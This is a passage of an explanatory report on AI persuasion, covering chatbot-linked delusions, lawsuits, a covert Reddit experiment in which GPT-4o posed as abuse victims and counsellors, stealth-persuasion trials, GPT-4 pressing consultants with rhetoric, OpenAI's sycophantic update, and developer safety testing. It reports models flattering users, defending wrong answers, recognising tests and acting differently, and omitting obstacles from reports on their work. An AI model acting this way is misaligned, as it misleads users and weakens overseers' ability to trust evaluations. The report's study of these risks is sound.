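| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | About 0.08% in one week |

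None of these figures measures how often chatbots cause delusions. Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients and OpenAI's is a share of users, so the similarity means little. Measuring how often chatbots cause delusions would take a study that followed chatbot users and similar non-users over time, ideally with access to the chat logs.

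Some of the people affected may not know it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, users in the Anthropic research gave potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had acted against their own values or judgement often regretted it later, but those who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them kept rating the conversations well. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the research, adds that potentially harmful conversations are becoming more common, although most use of AI is beneficial.

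### What the lawsuits allege

Some families blame chatbots for a relative's death, and one is suing Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after a teenager in the family reportedly died by suicide. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, an article on AI and health, says that the chatbot's flattering design and inadequate safeguards may have contributed to the death. The teenager had formed an emotional relationship with the chatbot, but that alone doesn't establish why the teenager died.

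On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that these cases followed dozens of private suits and suits by Florida and British Columbia.

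Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

OpenAI points to its parental controls and break reminders, and says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day and one spent five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

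The claims in these suits are allegations, and a court may never decide whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. A settlement could bring such changes without resolving the medical question. The most useful result for outsiders trying to judge the danger might be the release of chat logs and internal company documents as evidence.

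### The covert test on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write replies there under several anonymous accounts. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's real users did, according to Linch.

The model posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's members had not agreed to take part in an experiment and had no reason to doubt that these people were real. A victim of abuse could have confided in the fake counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

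Linch agrees that the test was unethical but thinks the lies made it more realistic, since a fraudster would lie too. Linch also compares the result with a test by OpenAI, in which paid raters judged GPT-4o's written arguments to be better than about 78% of human ones. The raters judged the quality of arguments, whereas the Zurich team looked at whether people changed their minds, so the gap between 78% and 98% doesn't show how much the lies helped.

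The deception in the test was realistic, but the attention people gave the arguments may not have been typical, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and expect to read them. The model was also compared mainly with ordinary members, not with professional persuaders. The result is good evidence that people can't count on recognising an AI in an online discussion, and that a moving personal story from a stranger may be invented. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who never asked for a debate.

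### Why public opinion has not visibly moved

Tadepalli found no sign that AI won votes for political campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections, although it should have if AI can out-argue experts. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

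This is weak evidence against a small effect, because the four-point polling error could easily have hidden a one-point gain from AI. Most of the money also went on advertisements, which can't answer a voter's objections. But the result is evidence against the idea that AI advertising can swing an election by itself.

A few campaigns tried text-message chatbots that could reply to voters. In one of them, only 1.7% of the voters contacted responded, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI had an effect of 12.9 points. Even if everyone who responded to the campaign had moved by that much, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

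Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. A Chinese article about a feature in *Science*, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), gives an example in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

Reaching people also costs money, even when the text is cheap to generate. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative.

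Persuaders outside the laboratory also have rivals. A voter who talks to one party's chatbot may later hear from the other party or from a sceptical relative. If both parties use equally good models, their effects may largely cancel out.

Foreign governments have had little visible success either. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five, and none attracted much of a real audience. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the most careful ones may be harder to catch.

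Linch gives this lack of visible impact more weight than the laboratory results. Linch's best guess is that current systems are between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Linch's later essay *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) adds that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have taken up AI at about the usual rate for office work. If AI could already do much of their work as well as they do, Linch would expect them to adopt it as eagerly as software engineers have.

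That argument is suggestive, but a sales team may hold back because customers dislike talking to machines, however persuasive the machines are. Linch's low ranking also doesn't contradict the experiments. Linch counts getting people to listen as part of the skill, so an AI could rank low even if it persuades those who do listen. The ranking is less reassuring for someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, because they are already listening.

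Linch remains worried despite the low ranking, and thinks AI could exceed the best human persuaders in the near future.

### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. These remarks were so clumsy that people noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much more subtle, and it wouldn't have to compete for their attention.

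In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 American voters use it, first for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

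| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

Few conversations gave an opportunity for the hidden persuasion, and after five weeks only a third of the participants had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested questions to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated shift was only about 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills seems to persuade much less than a full discussion.

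The trial is also the closest test so far of the argument that influence builds up over time. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect growing, and people whose chats offered more opportunities to influence them did not change their views more. But participants had only two or three conversations in eight weeks that mentioned basic income, far fewer than they would have with a companion that returned to the same theme every night.

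Hidden persuasion had a larger effect when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly favoured it or gave a balanced view. The slant's effect was about five times that of the hidden arguments about basic income, relative to how much people's answers normally varied, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. Users are therefore probably more vulnerable to persuasion when they ask about a contested subject than when a chatbot brings it up in passing.

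Users do not often ask about elections. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

Participants with the persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the other participants rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues think this could deter a company from making its chatbot persuasive. But participants used the persuasive chatbot just as much as the others used theirs, and the ratings differed by only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so an individual user might not notice the bias.

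The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so a better-known issue might have produced a smaller effect. But a determined company might get a larger effect by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, or by making it push harder. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

### What an average can hide

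The average shift of 0.05 points in the trial could come from one person in 40 moving by two points while the rest didn't move. Election results are even less informative about rare harms, because a few thousand people with delusions wouldn't affect the national vote.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. A sycophantic chatbot might make left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, leaving the average unchanged. If nearly everyone used similar chatbots, there would be few unaffected people to compare users with.

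These are good reasons not to treat unchanged averages as proof of safety, but they aren't evidence of hidden influence. Anyone who claims it exists still has to find the people affected. Doctors have begun to do that for delusions. The equivalent for political opinions would be to follow heavy users individually, with a comparison group, and look at the largest changes as well as the average.

### Light users, heavy users and people in distress

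This evidence gives light users little reason to stop using chatbots, since the occasional slanted remark will probably have little effect. Asking a chatbot about a contested question still calls for more care.

For heavy users, the subject of the conversations probably matters more than the hours spent. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm in conversations about personal matters, so five hours of programming help are less worrying than five hours about a failing marriage. Surveys link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but this may be because people who are already struggling turn to chatbots more.

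Lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and growing preoccupation with the chatbot are better warning signs than just how much time someone spends using it, and they can appear before a crisis. A friend or relative may notice these signs first, because people may be pleased with the conversations that mislead them.

People with a severe mental illness have the strongest reason to stay away from chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the Danish study, considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The evidence that chatbots cause harm is incomplete, but someone with such an illness loses little by not discussing their fears, or a belief that they have special powers, with a chatbot, and may avoid a serious relapse.

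The advice is harder to follow in a first episode, when people may not realise they are ill. Someone who has stopped sleeping, or whose chatbot keeps confirming that they have a secret mission, should stop the conversation and show it to a doctor or a person they trust. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or the emergency services instead of continuing to talk to the chatbot. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask about AI use, but patients and their families can mention it without being asked.

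## Precautions for organisations whose staff use AI

An organisation can have one employee talk to the AI and another make the decision, which a person acting alone can't do. The best reason to consider this is that when management consultants questioned a chatbot to check its answer, they mostly got more arguments for the same answer.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied when consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed. They sorted the persuasive tactics in its replies into three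 groups taken from Aristotle's account of rhetoric.

| Type of appeal | What GPT-4 did when challenged |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but called them minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user for leaving out data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first answer |
| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the user's wording, praised their contribution and wrote "we", as if to a partner |

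When challenged, GPT-4 escalated its replies, first giving many statistics, then apologising and flattering, and finally using a wider mix of tactics that made the exchange resemble a sales pitch. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of this material was unrequested data, and that its volume could lead consultants to override their own expert judgement.

The study doesn't show how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of these tactics, since it had no comparison group whose chatbot replied neutrally. The classification is also debatable, because showing the calculation to someone who asks where a figure came from might be persuasion or simply an answer to the question.

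Downes (2026) objects that the study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The model's age is a serious limitation. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models change their position when someone argues with them over several turns, and reports a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. A newer model might therefore give up a correct answer when challenged, rather than defend a wrong one as GPT-4 did.

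### Consultants who worked without AI

Downes's other doubt is easier to answer, because some BCG consultants worked on a case of this kind without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, randomly assigned 758 consultants to work with or without GPT-4. About half of them got a brand strategy case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 couldn't solve it reliably. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interview notes.

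| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most consultants without AI reached the answer that the researchers counted as correct, so that answer probably wasn't arbitrary. The consultants with GPT-4 did worse, but this may not be mainly because it persuaded them during an argument. Many may have accepted its first answer without arguing.

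This may have been common. Stackpole (2026) says in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the persuasion study involved 244 consultants, rather than 72. Exactly 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the difficult case in the earlier experiment, so the two studies probably share participants, and the 72 are probably those who tried to check the model in the chat. If so, about 70% never challenged it there, though some of them may have checked its work in other ways.

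The table also shows that the group with the guide to prompting did worst. Its gap from the other GPT-4 group could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that AI training always makes staff more careful. The groups with AI scored higher for coherence even though fewer of their answers were right, so a manager who judged the recommendations by their coherence would have favoured the less accurate groups.

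Banning AI would also mean losing its benefits. The other half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new product, a task much better suited to GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The less skilled half of the consultants improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the more skilled half.

Consultants had no obvious way to tell beforehand whether a task was one that AI could do. Models can do many more tasks now than in 2023, so a list of tasks that AI can't do soon goes out of date.

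### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Many organisations rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's output before anyone uses it. Randazzo, who discussed AI with pharmaceutical executives, told Walsh that the executives saw little cause for concern because they had humans in the loop. But a reviewer who settles every doubt by asking the model again depends on the model for both the answer and the check.

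Asking the model to reconsider is informative only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right and a reviewer challenges all of them.

| How the model responds to challenges | Right answers it keeps | Wrong answers it keeps | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It defends 90% of its answers, right or wrong | 72 | 18 | 80% |
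| It gives up 90% of its answers, right or wrong | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| It keeps 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 76 | 6 | 93% |

If a model is stubborn or sycophantic, an answer that survives a reviewer's challenge is no more likely to be right than before. A stubborn model may do more damage, because the reviewer comes away feeling that they have tested the answer.

In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, an opinion piece for technology executives, Ferrazzi and Smith report a similar pattern from their interviews with companies. Teams spend a lot of time reviewing AI output and become more confident in it, but their judgement doesn't necessarily improve.

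Human review can still be useful, but only if reviewers have information that didn't come from the model they are reviewing. The consultants without AI got the difficult case right more often than those with it, so people had something to contribute.

### Checking outside the conversation

Kellogg and colleagues advise staff to check facts outside the chat. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* illustrates this with an invented lawyer who doubts that a court case supports the chatbot's conclusion. When the lawyer asks it to double-check, the chatbot calls the problem a nuance and adds three more authorities, which the lawyer would also have to check. The lawyer instead reads the judgment and finds that it applies only to consumer contracts, whereas the client's contract is commercial.

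The researchers also recommend training staff to recognise the tactics. Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on checking AI output, lists three signs:

- the chatbot sounds more confident after an objection
- its replies get longer as the objections continue
- the user is now judging its reply to the objection instead of the original claim

A chatbot that is right may also explain itself at greater length, so the first two signs don't prove that anything is wrong. They are more useful as a cue to leave the chat and check the source. The evidence that such training helps is limited, because the briefings in the AI Watchdog trial had inconclusive results.

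Asking the model for neutral, academic answers might remove the flattery, but a dry reply with 30 facts in it could still be very persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that replies with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Staff would probably do better to ask for the three most important facts and the document that supports each one.

For organisations, Kellogg and colleagues recommend "judge agents", separate AI models that criticise the first model's output and raise counterarguments. Unlike a warden, which assesses the conversation, a judge assesses the work. It needs the original documents as well as the first model's answer. In the brand case, a judge that saw only GPT-4's analysis couldn't have found the missing clue, because the clue was in the interview notes. Even with the notes, a similar model might have overlooked it.

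Ferrazzi and Smith suggest alternatives, including a new session, a second model, or a person whose job is to verify the output. A new session is the cheapest. The model's earlier answer is no longer there to bias it, but it may repeat the same mistake.

They also describe Scout, a platform on which AI agents compete and vote while one of them acts as a critic. They give no results for it, so their description shows that a company can build such a system, but not whether the system catches more errors.

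### Separating the conversation from the decision

For important decisions, an organisation can have one person use the model and another, who never talks to it, make the decision. This goes further than checking facts outside the chat, which still leaves the decision to someone who has spent an hour talking to the model.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Talking with a model probably persuades people more than reading a message it wrote, so a person who only reads about the AI's findings should be less exposed to its influence. But the person who did talk to it can pass that influence on. A colleague who trusted the model might give a decision-maker recommendations like the coherent but wrong ones in the BCG experiment.

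The colleague should therefore pass on the evidence without the model's argument for a conclusion. A hiring manager, for example, could get each candidate's qualifications, work samples and references, but not the model's case for hiring one of them. The model may still have affected which facts the colleague selected. Deciding which facts to collect before anyone opens the chatbot reduces that problem.

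Decision-makers can also write down a provisional answer before they see the AI's. A doctor could note the most likely diagnosis, or a hiring panel could score the applications. The BCG experiment supports this only in part. Consultants working without AI did better on one case that GPT-4 got wrong, but the experiment didn't test what they would have done if they had seen GPT-4's advice afterwards. Some might have abandoned a right answer or kept a wrong one out of pride.

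On the experiment's difficult case, consultants without AI took about 7 minutes longer than those with GPT-4 alone, and about 14 more in every 100 got it right. Per 100 consultants, that is about 700 extra minutes for 14 more correct answers, or 50 minutes each, which is time well spent if a wrong answer would misdirect a large investment. Working unaided first and then consulting the AI would take longer still. On tasks that AI does well, the extra time might not improve the answers.

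The last measure is to delay large or hard-to-reverse decisions, so that the effect of any persuasive conversation has time to fade. A delay matters less for a decision-maker who has seen only the evidence.

### An example: choosing a supplier

Suppose a group of schools has three bids for a three-year catering contract worth £300,000. The office manager will use a chatbot to compare them, and the finance director will choose one.

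Before the office manager starts, the director reads the bids, ranks them provisionally and lists eight facts to collect about each company, such as the price per meal, the number of late deliveries last year and the fee for ending the contract early. It is also sensible to invite the bids without the chatbot's help, because a chatbot may favour some companies for reasons the buyer can't see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the products to promote. Business software could steer a buyer in the same way.

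The chatbot recommends the second company. When the office manager objects that the company's contract has a £25,000 exit fee, the chatbot apologises, calls such fees normal and lists six more advantages, including an app for parents. The office manager looks up the fee in all three contracts rather than arguing. They find that the other two companies charge nothing, and enter the figures in the table.

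The director receives a table of 24 facts, each with the page of the bid it came from. The table contains no recommendation and doesn't mention the app, which wasn't among the eight facts. If the office manager thinks the app matters, they can ask the director to add a row about apps for all three companies. The director then phones an existing customer of each company, scores the bids again and writes a sentence explaining any change from the first ranking. A good explanation gives a fact about a company, such as "The second company was late 14 times", rather than saying how thorough the analysis was.

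| Extra step | Time |
|---|---|
| The director ranks the bids and lists the facts to collect | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| The office manager checks 24 facts at 5 minutes each | 2 hours |
| The director phones three customers | 1 hour |
| The director scores the bids again and explains any change | 30 minutes |
| Total | 5 hours |

At £50 an hour, the precautions cost £250, less than 0.1% of the contract. They pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a £25,000 mistake by one percentage point. For a £200 order of printer paper, the same steps would cost more than the goods.

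The schools could also wait a week before signing. Waiting does little harm unless a bid expires in the meantime, but it's unclear from the evidence how long they should wait. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again only after a month or more, so their results don't show how much of the persuasive effect wears off in the first week.

A small charity may have only one person to do all of this. That person can still rank the bids first, collect the same facts about each company, and close the chat before deciding. They lose the protection of a second person who hasn't heard the chatbot's case, so the phone calls to customers matter more.

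### What official guidance adds

Official guidance supports human review but doesn't necessarily ensure that the reviewer is independent. Ferrazzi and Smith cite the *Generative AI Profile* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which notes that generative AI may need more human review, different levels of oversight, and better tracking and documentation, depending on the context and the risk.

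Those measures help against errors, but a bank could adopt all of them and remain open to undue influence. It could have a named employee approve every AI-assisted loan decision and keep complete records, while employees settled their doubts by asking the same chatbot. The bank would also need to require that evidence for approval come from outside the chat. Ferrazzi and Smith add that organisations should decide who may challenge the model, what evidence they need, and who may overrule it.

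Good records can help detect persuasion too, if someone checks them for it. An auditor could pick out the loans where an employee first objected to the chatbot's recommendation and then accepted it, and check whether the employee had seen a new fact in between or only a longer argument. Auditing 20 such cases a month at half an hour each would take ten hours. But logging conversations lets the bank read what staff write, and staff who worry about that may ask fewer questions or switch to a private chatbot that the bank can't audit.

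## What to do when a new model is released

An employee who has checked a chatbot's work for a year has some idea of when to trust it. Much of that experience may no longer apply once the developer replaces the model, which can happen without the employee noticing. Few outsiders other than government testers have used a new model before its release, so on the first day people depend on the developer for nearly everything they know about it. The developer may not have measured how much the model changes real people's opinions.

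### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

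The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which kinds of answer the model learns to give. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

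In an invented example of how this can happen, someone tells ChatGPT they are leaving their job to sell homemade candles, and the model could reply in two ways. Each signal scores both replies out of 10.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how they will pay the rent | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Calls the plan brave and brilliant | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

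Raising the weight switches training from favouring the question about rent to favouring the flattery, although neither reply's scores have changed. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, the would-be candle seller might give the compliment a thumbs-up today and regret it when the rent is due.

A written rule against flattery did not prevent this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already had a section on sycophancy.

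OpenAI also had warning signs before the launch, but they conflicted with its measurements.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
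| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The company relied on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped, because if people enjoy flattery, asking more of them only makes the developer more certain that they do.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was gone about five days after the first users received it.

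OpenAI then promised several changes:

- to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when only testers' impressions point to them
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to let volunteers try some models before release
- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The last promise matters to anyone who wants to be careful with new models. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users had no reason to be on their guard.

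Later documents suggest that the company kept at least some of these promises. In October 2026 it published a separate system card for an update. The card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on mental health and on deceiving users. Outsiders still can't tell from a system card whether the company would now stop a launch because a few testers were uneasy.

### What developers test for now

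Developers set thresholds in advance for certain severe risks, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracked persuasion this way until 2025. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A new OpenAI model could therefore be far more persuasive than the last one without crossing any of these thresholds.

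OpenAI tests some related behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental-health conversations with simulated users, and tests of whether the model deceives people about coding work or a broken search tool. These tests could expose a model that handles a crisis badly or hides its failures, but they don't measure how far a well-argued answer on a topic such as rent control shifts someone's opinion.

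Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in September 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The threshold, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls exploratory, applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, possibly causing severe harm.

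Google DeepMind bases its tests on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with real people, which is a clear advantage over tests with simulated people. The company's report on its more recent model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has a chapter of about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent testing.

But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. A threshold for deliberate misuse by others isn't designed to detect a developer's own mistake, such as OpenAI accidentally training the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to please users.

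Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign largely by itself. It used a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that this variant scored in the range for its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, and that the test appears saturated, meaning models score too high for it to distinguish between strong ones. The test uses simulations, so the score doesn't measure how many real people such a campaign would persuade.

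In November Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is the one most people can use. Their system card again has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic still bases decisions about its main risk thresholds on an overall impression of the data, though the impression is usually right.

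| Developer | What its tests are about | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How well a model without refusals runs a simulated influence campaign | How much real people would change their minds, and whether the ordinary version slants its advice |
| Google DeepMind | Whether someone could use the model to manipulate people on a scale that causes severe harm | Unintended flattery, and harm too small to count as severe |
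| OpenAI | How the model treats simulated users in distress, and whether it deceives users about its work | How persuasive it is |

These differences make the developers hard to compare. Anthropic's high score doesn't mean that Claude is more manipulative than ChatGPT, because OpenAI has no matching threshold. Punishing a company for publishing a worrying number would reward the companies that published less.

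### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test might hide its flattery, or it might behave a little more formally and otherwise act the same. The 43% doesn't distinguish between these cases. The audits also covered much more than persuasion.

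OpenAI has a similar problem. It saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Good test results before release are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they were when models seldom recognised a test. Reports from ordinary users are less affected by this problem, which is one reason to wait for them.

### Why the evidence comes too late

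The best study of AI's persuasiveness, the contest with experts by Hackenburg and colleagues, first appeared in June 2026 and tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released a more capable model that same month (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By December people were using GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the study couldn't have included.

Linch finds it hard to know how persuasive AI systems were even three months ago, and thinks people understand AI's persuasiveness much less well than its skill in mathematics or cybersecurity. A mathematics test can run overnight without any participants, while a persuasion experiment needs thousands of people, and then months more to find out whether the effect lasts.

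Suppose a university team had begun studying version 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic published the model's card, and had needed only three months to recruit participants, hold the conversations and write up the results. The team would have finished on 1 December, but Anthropic had already replaced the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A follow-up after one month would have delayed the results until January.

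Results from older models are still useful, because the conditions that make a conversation persuasive probably change more slowly than the models do. But nobody can tell how persuasive a new model is from how persuasive its predecessor was. Updates made GPT-4o more persuasive within months, and future updates could just as well make a model less persuasive.

### How long to wait

Someone who refuses to use a model until researchers have measured its persuasiveness may never use a current one. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was Anthropic's newest model for about 69 days, counting from the date of its card. Waiting a short time after release is a much smaller sacrifice.

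| Wait | Share of the 69 days given up | What people may know by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | The first users' complaints, and whether the developer has made an emergency change |
| 2 weeks | 20% | More complaints, and outsiders' criticism of the system card |
| 1 month | 43% | Perhaps the first small outside tests |
| 3 months | All of it | Perhaps the results of one full persuasion experiment |

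A user who had waited a week before using the new version of GPT-4o in April 2025 would have missed the faulty model. Criticism of a system card can also appear within days. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card appeared two days after the release, and cheema's objection a day later.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early, so it seems sensible to wait one or two weeks before asking a new model personal or important questions. This is a judgement based on one well-documented failure. Tasks like converting a recipe or renaming files don't require a wait.

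A week won't expose every fault. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users noticed it within days. They would be much slower to notice a model that consistently made one kind of mortgage sound a little safer. A trouble-free first week is also weak evidence about conversations that go on for months, like those of the girl in the London hospital.

Waiting a week also works only if other people use the model in the meantime, because otherwise the complaints would just start a week later. Plenty of people want the newest model at once, and developers sometimes stagger a release. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Early use by organisations may reveal faults in office work, but a company that tests a model on spreadsheets is unlikely to find out how it talks to someone whose marriage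 is failing.

Many users can't stay with the old model because the developer replaces it for everyone, but they can still postpone a conversation. Someone who opens ChatGPT to discuss a divorce and finds a new model could talk to a friend that evening and come back to the chatbot the following week.

### When the newer model is the safer one

The main objection to waiting is that the update may fix faults in the old model. In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. A distressed user who stayed with the older model out of distrust for new ones would have got worse answers for longer.

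Newer models have also improved in some ways. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mowshowitz's review quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most such tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A model that behaves better in coding tasks also isn't necessarily less manipulative in conversation.

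Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how bad the old model's faults are and how often updates introduce new ones. In a hypothetical case, the old model answers 10 out of 1,000 distressed users badly, and an update reduces that number by 65%.

- Waiting means 6.5 more bad answers per 1,000 users.
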